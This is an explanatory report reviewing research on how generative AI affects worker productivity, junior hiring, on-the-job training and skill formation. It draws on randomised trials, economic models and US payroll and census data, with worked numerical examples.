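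Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar levelling effect in writing. They had 453 professionals write two short pieces, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let a random half use ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, and graders who didn't know which texts involved it rated the work 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first piece became both faster and better, while those who had done well only became faster. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

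These low scorers weren't beginners, however. The participants had worked in their occupations for about ten years on average, so the experiment shows that AI helped weaker writers, but not necessarily junior ones.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combined randomised trials of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. Developers with access to a tool that suggests the next lines of code completed 26% more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan.

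All three tools are now outdated. The support agents were already using theirs in 2020, and ChatGPT was only a few months old when Noy and Zhang ran their experiment in early 2023. Each tool offered text for a person to accept, whereas current AI agents can carry out a whole assignment.

### Programmers with more experience

Later studies of programmers are less consistent. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of code changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%.

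Although newcomers used AI more, they seemed to benefit less. Daniotti and colleagues compared each programmer's output over time and found that going from no AI use to 29% was associated with a 6.2% rise in commits among senior users, but no significant gain among early-career users. Senior programmers may be quicker to spot AI's mistakes. But the study measures experience by years of activity on GitHub, so an experienced programmer who joined GitHub last year counts as a newcomer, and more commits don't always mean more useful software.

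Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that used the agent in Cursor, an AI coding program. These companies merged 39% more proposed code changes into their software after the agent arrived, according to Plushcap's summary. Senior developers accepted the agent's code more often than junior ones, by 6% for each standard deviation of experience. They were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation, LeadDev reported. Perhaps they gave it clearer instructions or chose tasks it could do. They may instead have checked its code less, but Sarkar's evidence on planning makes that explanation less plausible.

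*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the newest large comparison, covers more than 100,000 programmers and three generations of AI tools. Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but before adopters started using the tools, their commits had followed the same trend as those of similar non-adopters.

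The least active programmers had the largest percentage gains, as in the early experiments, but the most active programmers gained the most in absolute terms. The table shows the effect of agents that work alongside the programmer. Its last column is approximate because it is the product of the two columns before it.

| Programmers by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Gain with agents | Extra commits a week |
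|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

A company pays for output, so a 62% gain for someone who already produces a lot may be worth far more than a tripling for someone who produces little. In the call centre, by contrast, the best agents gained nothing on either measure. Activity is also a poor guide to seniority, because a senior engineer who spends the week in meetings may commit very little code.

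The AI evaluator METR ran trials with only experienced open-source developers. In the first, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use the AI tools of early 2025. This fits the early experiments quite well, since people who know a project thoroughly have little to gain from suggestions and may lose time checking them.

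METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools from August 2025. The ten original developers who took part again needed about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits needed 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to include no effect. They probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR therefore thinks experienced developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026, but it can't say how much more. Neither trial included beginners, so the results don't show whether they gain more than experienced developers.

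The rule that AI helps beginners most is most reliable where the AI suggests and the person decides. Ide and Talamàs also predict this, since in their model assistant AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most and autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable. Studies of coding agents measure experience too differently to settle whether the rule fails for autonomous tools.

### When customers buy more

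If the early experiments are right and beginners gain most from AI, their higher output could add or remove jobs, depending on the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%).

If workers produce 30% more per hour and labour is the only cost, each unit costs 1/1.3, or 77%, of what it did. If prices fall by as much, sales rise to 1.3 to the power of the elasticity. Dividing by the extra output per worker gives the labour the firm needs:

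new employment ÷ old employment = (new productivity ÷ old productivity)^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Employment if productivity rises 15% | Employment if productivity rises 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Down 13% | Down 23% |
| 0.5 | Down 7% | Down 12% |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 7% | Up 14% |

A firm that keeps the savings as profit instead of cutting its prices belongs in the first row, however its customers would have responded to lower prices. Noy and Zhang suggest that demand for programming could expand massively if it became cheaper, while demand for advertising may have less room to grow.

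The evidence on software isn't yet as encouraging as that. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions and found more new products overall since mid-2025, but no rise in how much people used new products in their first three months. Many apps were already free, so cheaper programming couldn't lower their price, and the figures leave out software that companies write for their own use. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, which Melas-Kyriazi wrote for the company that sells Cursor, reports that better models led developers at 500 companies using Cursor to use more AI. But demand for AI may grow without more demand for developers.

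The formula treats all workers alike, so it can't show whether beginners get their share of any new jobs. In the call centre, they might get more than their share. Suppose a new agent earns $15 an hour and an experienced one earns $20. Without AI, the new agent solves 1.8 problems an hour, at $8.33 each, and the experienced agent solves 2.5, at $8.00 each. After two months with the assistant, the new agent also solves 2.5 an hour, at $6.00 each, while the experienced agent's speed and cost per problem stay the same. The company then has a good reason to prefer beginners, as long as the assistant can't do the job without a person.

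### When a senior can use the tool directly

Noy and Zhang's experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI's help will protect beginners' jobs. A third of the people who had access to ChatGPT submitted its first answer unedited. About half said they had edited it, but most of these spent no more than two minutes doing so. Their grades were no higher than those of unedited ChatGPT text. Weak and strong writers' results became more alike largely because both groups were submitting ChatGPT's work.

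This result is ambiguous for the weak writer's employer. ChatGPT makes the employee much better at writing press releases, but it also helps anyone else who types in the request, including the manager who assigned it. Noy and Zhang ask whether the best way to produce advertising with ChatGPT is to have one senior manager direct it or ten junior staff write prompts and edit the results. Both arrangements could produce the same advertisements, but the first would leave much less work for beginners.

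Even if juniors keep doing the work, making them faster may not help a team much if a senior has to approve what they produce. Suppose four junior programmers each finish five changes a week, and the senior has time to review 20. If AI lets each junior finish ten, the senior can still review only 20, so the team needs only two juniors unless AI also speeds up reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of such a bottleneck. All three generations of tools together raised the number of commits by 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other in making software. This protects whoever reviews and releases the software, which in some teams includes juniors. The study doesn't record who does what.

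Hosseini and Lichtinger bring these possibilities together in a model where juniors do a firm's simpler tasks and seniors do the harder ones. AI changes the demand for juniors in three ways: it takes over some of their tasks, makes them faster at the rest, and lets them do some work that used to require a senior. Suppose ten juniors work 400 hours a week in total, 160 of them on summaries that AI can write by itself. If the firm's output stays the same, the first effect alone leaves 240 hours of work for juniors.

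| | Junior hours a week |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 |
| AI writes the summaries | −160 |
| Juniors become 30% more productive at their other tasks | −55 |
| Juniors take over some of the seniors' work | +30 |
| After AI | 215 |

The firm needs between five and six juniors instead of ten, even though every junior has become more capable. To keep all ten, it would need nearly twice as much work. A trial that times people on a task measures only the second of the three changes.

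In this model, juniors benefit when AI helps them more than it helps seniors, because more of the seniors' work moves to them. But this may not happen much in practice. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to standard task descriptions. After 2023, at firms that were hiring people to introduce generative AI, tasks exposed to AI became less common in advertisements for juniors but not in those for seniors. Tasks typical of seniors did not measurably move into junior jobs.

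This is better evidence for the model than a fall in junior employment would be, because it bears on how the fall happens. But job advertisements are an imperfect record of what people do at work. The model also assumes that AI takes over only juniors' tasks, and the result could be quite different if AI took over seniors' tasks too.

Rost and Stephany point out that task complexity can also help tell the explanations apart. If firms need fewer juniors only because each one produces more, demand for them should fall for both simple and complex tasks, whereas if AI is taking over tasks, demand should fall mainly for simple ones. The German managers in their survey were clearly less willing to use AI instead of a beginner for complex work, which supports the second explanation, although both could be true.

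### What trials with fixed staff leave out

Most of the experiments follow people who already have a job or an assigned task. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond say their data don't cover wages, overall labour demand or the skills of the people the firm hired. They think a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more of them, or might try to develop AI that replaces them altogether.

Hiring could fall even if no jobs disappear. In their results, fewer agents quit after they got the assistant, mainly because newer ones stayed. If a call centre has 1,000 agents and 40% leave each year, it has to hire 400 a year to keep its size. If only 30% leave, it hires 300. Beginners looking for work then find a quarter fewer openings, even though AI has made the beginners already working there better at the job.

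A short trial also measures what AI can do now, while an employer hiring a graduate is thinking several years ahead. A firm that expects AI to do the graduate's work by itself in two years may not hire anyone, even if current AI can only help with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this as a reason junior hiring fell so soon after ChatGPT's release, though they can't test it directly. If firms have overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover. Firms that expect to need experienced staff later still have a reason to hire beginners, because beginners gain experience by doing the work.

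A more informative experiment would give AI to some firms or departments at random and record whom they hired over the next few years. The comparison group would have to go without AI throughout, and METR has already struggled to find enough developers willing to do half their tasks without it.

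## Why would a firm stop training beginners it will need later?

A firm that will need experienced staff in ten years can let other firms train them and then hire them away with higher pay. The economist Gary Becker used this to explain why firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills, which are just as useful to a competitor. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano argues that AI makes the problem worse because it does the work beginners used to do in return for their training.

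### Paying for training with routine work

A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The associate accepts lower pay at first in exchange for learning skills that will be worth much more later. By the time a rival makes an offer, the firm has already recovered the cost of training.

Routine work at low pay is nearly all that most beginners can offer a firm in exchange for training. Most have no savings, and borrowing is hard because a bank can't repossess what someone has learned. A promise to repay the firm later is hard to enforce because the firm can't force a trained employee to stay. Luis Rayo, who studies these arrangements with Garicano, says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing."

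Suppose training a beginner costs $300,000 over three years, in wages and senior colleagues' time, and the beginner's routine work brings in $300,000. The firm recovers the full cost by the end of the training, so it loses nothing if the beginner then leaves. If AI takes over two-thirds of that work, the beginner brings in only $100,000 and the firm loses $200,000. If half the beginners leave once they are trained, the firm loses $400,000 for each one who stays. Hiring someone with three years' experience from a rival might cost an extra $100,000 in pay and recruiters' fees, so the firm does that instead.

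If every firm stops training beginners, experienced workers become scarce and their wages rise until training pays again. But firms that resume training then still have to wait years for their beginners to gain experience.

### When does training still pay?

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a career in which AI takes over the easier work and may also make fully trained people more productive. Whether the career survives depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

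ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI may end the career.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. The firm keeps everything a trainee produces above a basic wage, and the trainee can leave at any time and sell their knowledge elsewhere. If the firm taught everything in the first month, the trainee would leave in the second. So it teaches gradually and always holds back enough to make staying worthwhile. If people discount future income at a rate r of 20% a year, the trainee's output can grow by 20% a year at most. In today's money, each year of training is then worth the same to the firm as the trainee's starting output:

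profit from training = years of training × graduate's output × e^(−r × years)

Longer training gives the firm more years of cheap work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level of output. Profit is highest when training lasts 1/r years (five years here) and the trainee starts at the graduate's output divided by e. AI that can only do work below that starting level doesn't affect the bargain.

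Suppose a graduate produces $200,000 a year, and recruiting and settling in each trainee costs $200,000.

| | AI matches a novice who produces $50,000 a year | AI matches a novice who produces $160,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise leverage ratio | 4 | 1.25 |
| Trainee's starting output | $73,600 | $160,000 |
| Length of training | 5 years | 1.1 years |
| Firm's profit before onboarding costs | $368,000 | $179,000 |
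| Firm's profit after onboarding costs | $168,000 | −$21,000 |

In the first case, the firm would start the trainee at the $73,600 level anyway, and AI can't do work at that level. In the second, AI can do that work at almost no cost, so the firm has to bring the trainee up to the $160,000 level immediately. The firm then has little knowledge left to hold back, and the trainee graduates after about 13 months. The faster training is excellent for anyone who gets a place, but the firm now loses money on each trainee, so it stops offering places.

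A firm doesn't have to stop training beginners when the ratio falls below e. With onboarding costs of $100,000, the firm in the second case would still make a profit. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, says the risk of collapse is greatest where onboarding is expensive. AI could also keep the career viable by making graduates more productive. The ratio would rise above e again if a graduate's output exceeded about $435,000.

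The ratio is hard to use. A firm can test what AI does today, but a trainee's output in five years depends on AI that nobody has built yet. The ratio's definition has also changed. Garicano's slides and Kellogg Insight compare an expert who uses AI with AI working alone, which could give a firm a different answer than the earlier definition would.

### Who beginners learn from

Even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, beginners may have worse teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people are novices for the first half of their career and experts for the second. Novices do the routine tasks that machines can't, and become as good as the expert they worked for. The best methods spread because each leading expert trains several novices, who later train several more.

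If AI lets the leading experts manage with three novices each instead of four, the fourth goes to a less capable expert and later passes on what they learned there. In the long run, output grows according to:

growth factor per generation = (novices per expert)^θ

θ (theta) is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5, output doubles each generation with four novices per expert, but grows by only 73% with three. Every novice has a job in both cases, so employment figures would not show the slower growth.

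Nobody has yet tracked whether AI is moving beginners to worse teachers. Ide cites press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but he calls these anecdotal. He also cites better evidence that nearby colleagues matter, from a study by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais of a large company that closed offices and later called staff back. Young engineers who sat with experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to poach them, as Becker would have predicted.

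### Why firms may automate too much

Suppose training with a leading tax lawyer would raise a trainee's lifetime earnings by $100,000, in today's money, compared with the next-best place. The trainee already works for the lowest pay possible, and AI could do the same routine work for $20,000 less. The trainee would pay the lawyer $20,000 to keep the place, but has no savings and can't borrow against future skill. So the lawyer uses AI and gains $20,000, while the trainee loses $100,000 and the people the trainee would later have trained lose something too.

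In Ide's model, this happens with the most sought-after experts, because only their trainees have already bid their own pay down to the minimum. He sets that minimum at zero, which stands for long hours at modest pay. He cites newspaper reports that junior investment bankers, for example, routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week.

The result can reverse if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, although it comes from studies of junior employment, which don't show who trained whom.

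Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, find a reason for excessive automation that doesn't depend on what trainees can pay. Each firm is too small to affect how fast workers across the economy learn, so it ignores its own contribution to their learning. In the model, people learn by doing tasks and later become managers, who use AI to create new tasks. If learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI helps managers create more tasks for beginners to learn from. In the other, AI takes over existing tasks until nobody learns at work. A general tax on AI would discourage task creation as well as automation, so the paper proposes taxing profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks.

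### How much growth could be lost?

A September 2025 version of Ide's paper put numbers on the loss. In that version, beginners learn more if they do more of the routine work alongside experts. His formulas reduce to:

new growth factor = old growth factor × (1 − a × s)^(θ/T)

Here a is the share of beginners' tasks that firms automate, and T is the number of years in each half of a career. The share s is how much of the next generation's knowledge depends on beginners' work, as opposed to independent innovation. Ide assumes annual growth of 2%, a θ of 0.5 and a T of 20, and his results imply that s is about 0.42. Automating 5% of the tasks then gives:

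1.02 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.42)^0.025 = 1.0195

Growth falls from 2% to 1.95% a year. Automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35 percentage points. Both scenarios also include a one-off productivity gain from AI in 2035, based on other economists' estimates.

| Beginners' tasks automated | Annual growth | One-off gain from AI | When the gain is used up | Output in 2100, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
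| 5% | 1.95% | 0.71% | 2050 | 2.72% lower |
| 30% | 1.65% | 7% | 2055 | 14.15% lower |

Most of this damage would occur only if beginners' work never came back. If it returned to its old level in 2055, output would stay only 0.36% below its path without AI in the first scenario and 0.01% below in the second.

Ide presents the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out any help AI gives with innovation, which could outweigh the whole effect, since even the larger loss is only about a third of a percentage point a year. It also leaves out new tasks for beginners, any teaching by AI, and the possibility that beginners learn nothing from some routine work. The calculation treats the gain from AI as a single jump, which is probably its least realistic assumption because AI has kept improving. If AI eventually replaces the experts too, the lack of trained successors would matter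 much less.

### What happens to learning when AI helps with the work

In the models, people learn by doing the work, and a randomised experiment by two Anthropic researchers supports this assumption. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. According to Anthropic, all of them had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio. Everyone built two features with Trio and then took a quiz, but only a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help while building.

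The group with AI scored around 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. (Most accounts give the gap as 17%, which is close to these scores only if it means percentage points.) The AI group took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. So the engineers using AI learned less without saving much time.

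The engineers' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, and people who ask good questions might have done well anyway, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the experiment's two groups. The experiment also tested only one short session with a chat assistant, so it can't show whether someone who works with AI for three years ends up less skilled or picks up other skills in the time saved.

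*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for similar effects outside the laboratory. It finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones in a way that fits AI-assisted practice, but it can't show that AI caused the change.

Surgery offers evidence from a longer period, though it involves robots rather than AI. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019), one of the works Ide draws on, compared open surgery with robotic surgery at American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees learned by doing more and more of the operation. A surgeon using a robot needs much less help, so trainees had far less to do, and only a minority became competent. Those who did had specialised early, rehearsed outside the operating theatre, and taken on difficult work with less supervision than the rules required. The hospitals were still taking trainees, so beginners can lose training even when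 they are still hired.

*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) suggests how the same thing might happen in software. Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers and eight "juniors" in South Korea, the latter being students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. They concluded that seniors now use AI for the small bug fixes and routine coding that once went to beginners. Students also felt pressure to use AI in their courses because everyone else did. The researchers found all 14 people through their own contacts. The interviews suggest what to look for in companies, but they don't measure anyone's skill.

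### Do beginners need the routine work?

An associate who reviews 1,000 contracts probably learns more from the first 50 than from the last 500. In an extension of his model, Ide finds that automating tasks that teach nothing makes firms more efficient without slowing the spread of knowledge. New tools can also create better work to learn from. Spreadsheets replaced clerks' arithmetic, but junior analysts then had complex formulas to check.

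If AI does all the easy work, beginners have to start with something harder. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that a firm can then produce its own senior staff only by giving juniors work that AI can't do, letting them do it unaided and holding them responsible for it. Their early work will be worse than a senior's, so the quality of the firm's work will suffer while they learn. This might teach people faster than years of document review, but it is hard to persuade clients to pay for a beginner's advice.

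AI could also do some of the teaching. In Choudhuri's (2026) survey of 331 Microsoft developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, people reported learning new skills with AI, and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports, so the engineers who asked conceptual questions in the Trio experiment are better evidence that people can learn with AI. However, Ide worries in the 2025 version of his paper that people may put less effort into learning if they expect to rely on AI later.

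*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that beginners could practise on simulated cases instead of real ones. A trainee lawyer could negotiate the same contract 20 times against an AI opponent without harming a client. But no client pays for a simulation, so beginners would have to pay for practice instead of earning while they learn. They may be able to afford it if simulated practice is much cheaper than a partner's time.

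Governments could pay part of the cost. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement-heavy work, according to Silicon Continent. Kellogg Insight also mentions contracts under which trainees would accept lower pay for a period after qualifying. Rayo prefers that universities train students until they are worth more than AI on their first day at work. In the worked example, that would save the firm the cost of training someone to the $160,000 level, but it would not lengthen the training period.

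### Firms that are hiring more beginners

Some firms have decided to hire more beginners. IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. It had rewritten junior jobs so that software developers, for example, would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. This is close to the approach that follows from Garicano and Rayo's model, since it starts beginners on work that AI can't easily do. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, set a goal in September 2025 of hiring 1,111 interns in 2026.

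Both figures are plans, and IBM's is hard to interpret without the number it started from. Cloudflare's interns also stay for months rather than years, so the company can watch over a thousand possible recruits at work without committing to train any of them for a career.

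## Has employment of young US workers fallen in AI-exposed jobs?

Payroll records count the people firms actually pay, so they are better evidence than plans like IBM's and Cloudflare's, which can't show whether American employers as a whole are taking on fewer beginners. ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, serves firms with more than 26 million employees. It let Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyse anonymised records from some of those firms. The August 2026 version of their paper follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.

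The economists ranked occupations by the β exposure score, divided them into five groups, and counted the workers of each age in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. About 30% of the records had no job title. They filled these gaps, where possible, with the same worker's title from another month. Using these titles changed the size of the results but not their direction. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 12% with the filled-in titles and by 8% without them.

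### How an 11% fall becomes a 19% shortfall

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110:

shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19%

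The 19% is therefore a relative decline, and nearly half of the gap behind it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

The 19% also isn't directly comparable with the study's better-known estimates, because those were adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm and the 19% wasn't. If a bank halved its recruitment for every kind of job, for example, the adjustment would remove that general cut and leave only the difference between the bank's more and less exposed jobs. With this adjustment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a relative decline of 13%, using data to July 2025, and raised it to 16% with data to September. By the unadjusted measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months, not the six you get by subtracting 13% from 19%.

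The economists explain the change in a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. After they improved their data processing, the adjusted estimates still pointed in the same direction but depended more on the choices they made in setting up the calculation. The simple comparison avoids those choices, but it also reflects the effects of anything else that happened to firms with many exposed jobs.

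A shortfall of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are out of work, either. Suppose 57 of every 100 young workers have exposed jobs, as in the payroll sample in 2022, and 43 have other jobs. If four people who would have taken exposed jobs take other ones, exposed employment falls to 53 and other employment rises to 47. That is a 15% shortfall in exposed employment relative to other employment, although all 100 people still have work.

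Some of this may have happened, but it can't be the whole explanation. Overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by 1.9%, while employment rose in every older group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40. The decline was also spread across many kinds of work. Employment of young people rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but in only about 30% of the most exposed ones.

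### Fewer hires, not more departures

The payroll records show no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with about 6% in the whole sample. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall among them reduces total employment by less than 1%.

Experienced workers in exposed jobs did about as well as those in other jobs. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat older workers as a useful comparison because a general slump in exposed occupations should have affected them too.

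Since 2022, hiring and separations have both slowed at all ages. Among young workers, hiring slowed more in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, while separations slowed at least as much. The employment gap therefore came from hiring, not from young people leaving exposed jobs faster. Slower hiring quickly reduces employment in this age group, because workers leave the group when they turn 26 even if they keep their jobs.

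But separations include resignations and dismissals, so a larger fall in resignations could hide a rise in dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California by Hyman and co-authors that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI. The payroll records therefore show that reduced hiring explains the gap at these firms, but they don't rule out layoffs caused by AI.

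Base pay has changed much less than employment. A pay cut might not show up in a simple average, because when a firm hires fewer beginners, the young people who remain have been there longer and earn more. The economists therefore looked separately at new recruits and at people who stayed with the same firm. Among young recruits, starting pay had no clear relationship with AI exposure. Among people who stayed, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the differences were small and appeared at all ages.

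This result conflicts with the 6.3% relative fall in juniors' starting pay that Azar and colleagues found at exposed firms. The payroll records are probably better evidence on base pay, since many of the salaries in Azar's data were estimates. But the payroll records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. Employers also dislike cutting pay, so when demand for beginners falls, they may hire fewer at the old salary instead of offering less.

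### Why the age gap depends on how people use AI

If AI is causing the gap, young people should do worst in occupations where AI does tasks on its own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. For each occupation, they measured how much people used Claude to automate work, how much they used it to complement their own work, and how much they used it overall. They then estimated how each measure related to employment growth, holding the other two constant.

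The table shows their results with the March 2025 usage data and the overall gap for each age group. The usage columns show how much employment growth differs when each type of use is one standard deviation higher.

| Age | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed | More automating use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.8 points | +1.6 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
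| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The link between AI use that automates work and lower employment is strongest for the youngest workers, weakens steadily with age, and is statistically clear only up to age 30. AI use that complements workers has no clear link with employment below age 40 and is associated with small employment gains above 40. Usage data from September 2025 to April 2026 show a similar pattern, although the estimate for complementary use among the youngest workers became slightly negative.

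Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on mechanism. It is more informative than the overall gap because a general downturn in office work wouldn't obviously hit young people harder in occupations where AI use is more automating. But the usage data date from years after the gap began to open. Firms that had already cut junior posts for other reasons might then have used Claude to do that work, which would produce the same correlation.

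The test of codified and tacit knowledge is weaker. The economists scored an occupation's reliance on codified knowledge mainly by how much formal education it requires, and partly by its use of subjects such as mathematics and law. They based the tacit score on required work experience and on-the-job training, as well as activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts.

The link between codified knowledge and slower growth in young employment was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. That isn't surprising, since education is a large part of the codified-knowledge score, but it means the test can't separate AI's effect on the value of textbook knowledge from anything else that has hurt graduate jobs. The link between tacit knowledge and faster employment growth among experienced workers remained significant after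 the same adjustment. The idea that experience has become more valuable therefore has better support than the idea that AI has replaced what graduates learned at university.

The decline among young workers also varied by sex and region. It was steeper for women, who more often work in exposed occupations. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

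### The gap is much smaller in a national survey

Compared with the US economy, the sample of ADP clients has very few firms with under ten employees, too many large firms, and a higher share of exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The latest survey available was from 2024, so they compared the two sources from 2022 to 2024.

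| Young employment growth in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed | Payroll sample | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The survey's overall estimate has a margin of error from −5.5 to +1.1 points, so it is consistent with no gap. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, like those in the payroll sample, made almost no difference.

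The payroll sample and the national survey agree closely on professional, information and financial services, which include many of the classic junior office jobs. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than other jobs. For example, a graduate who would once have joined an insurance company might take an administrative job at a hospital instead. If only the insurer is in the payroll sample, an exposed job seems to have disappeared. The national survey also counts the hospital job, so it shows no loss.

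Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which affected how many people each survey respondent represents. When the economists counted each respondent equally, the survey's overall gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points. That is still far smaller than the gap in the payroll sample, so applying the 19% shortfall to all young Americans would probably exaggerate the national decline.

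The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, is more up to date but includes few young people in any one occupation. Using this survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found little disruption overall, but some decline in employment among 20- to 24-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used data from the same survey up to September 2026 to compare people aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49. Employment in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs, had fallen about 12% more for the younger group. The number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed, so this too was a relative decline. But when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, regardless of size, the difference shrank to 2% and could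 easily have been due to chance.

### What government wage records add

Government wage records cover far more people than a survey and aren't limited to firms that use ADP. Employers report wages to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau links each worker to an employer, as Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. The data take four to six months to arrive.

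*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used these records to follow workers aged 22 to 24. In the 20% of industries most exposed to AI, measured state by state, their employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries. In most sectors, greater exposure was linked to lower employment of young workers. Young workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than elsewhere.

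Tucker also found that the hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but mostly because the rate is a share of young employees, and there were fewer of them. For example, an industry with 1,000 young workers that hires 100 each quarter has a hiring rate of 10%. If it later has 880 young workers and hires 88 each quarter, the rate is 10% again, but 12 fewer people are hired each quarter.

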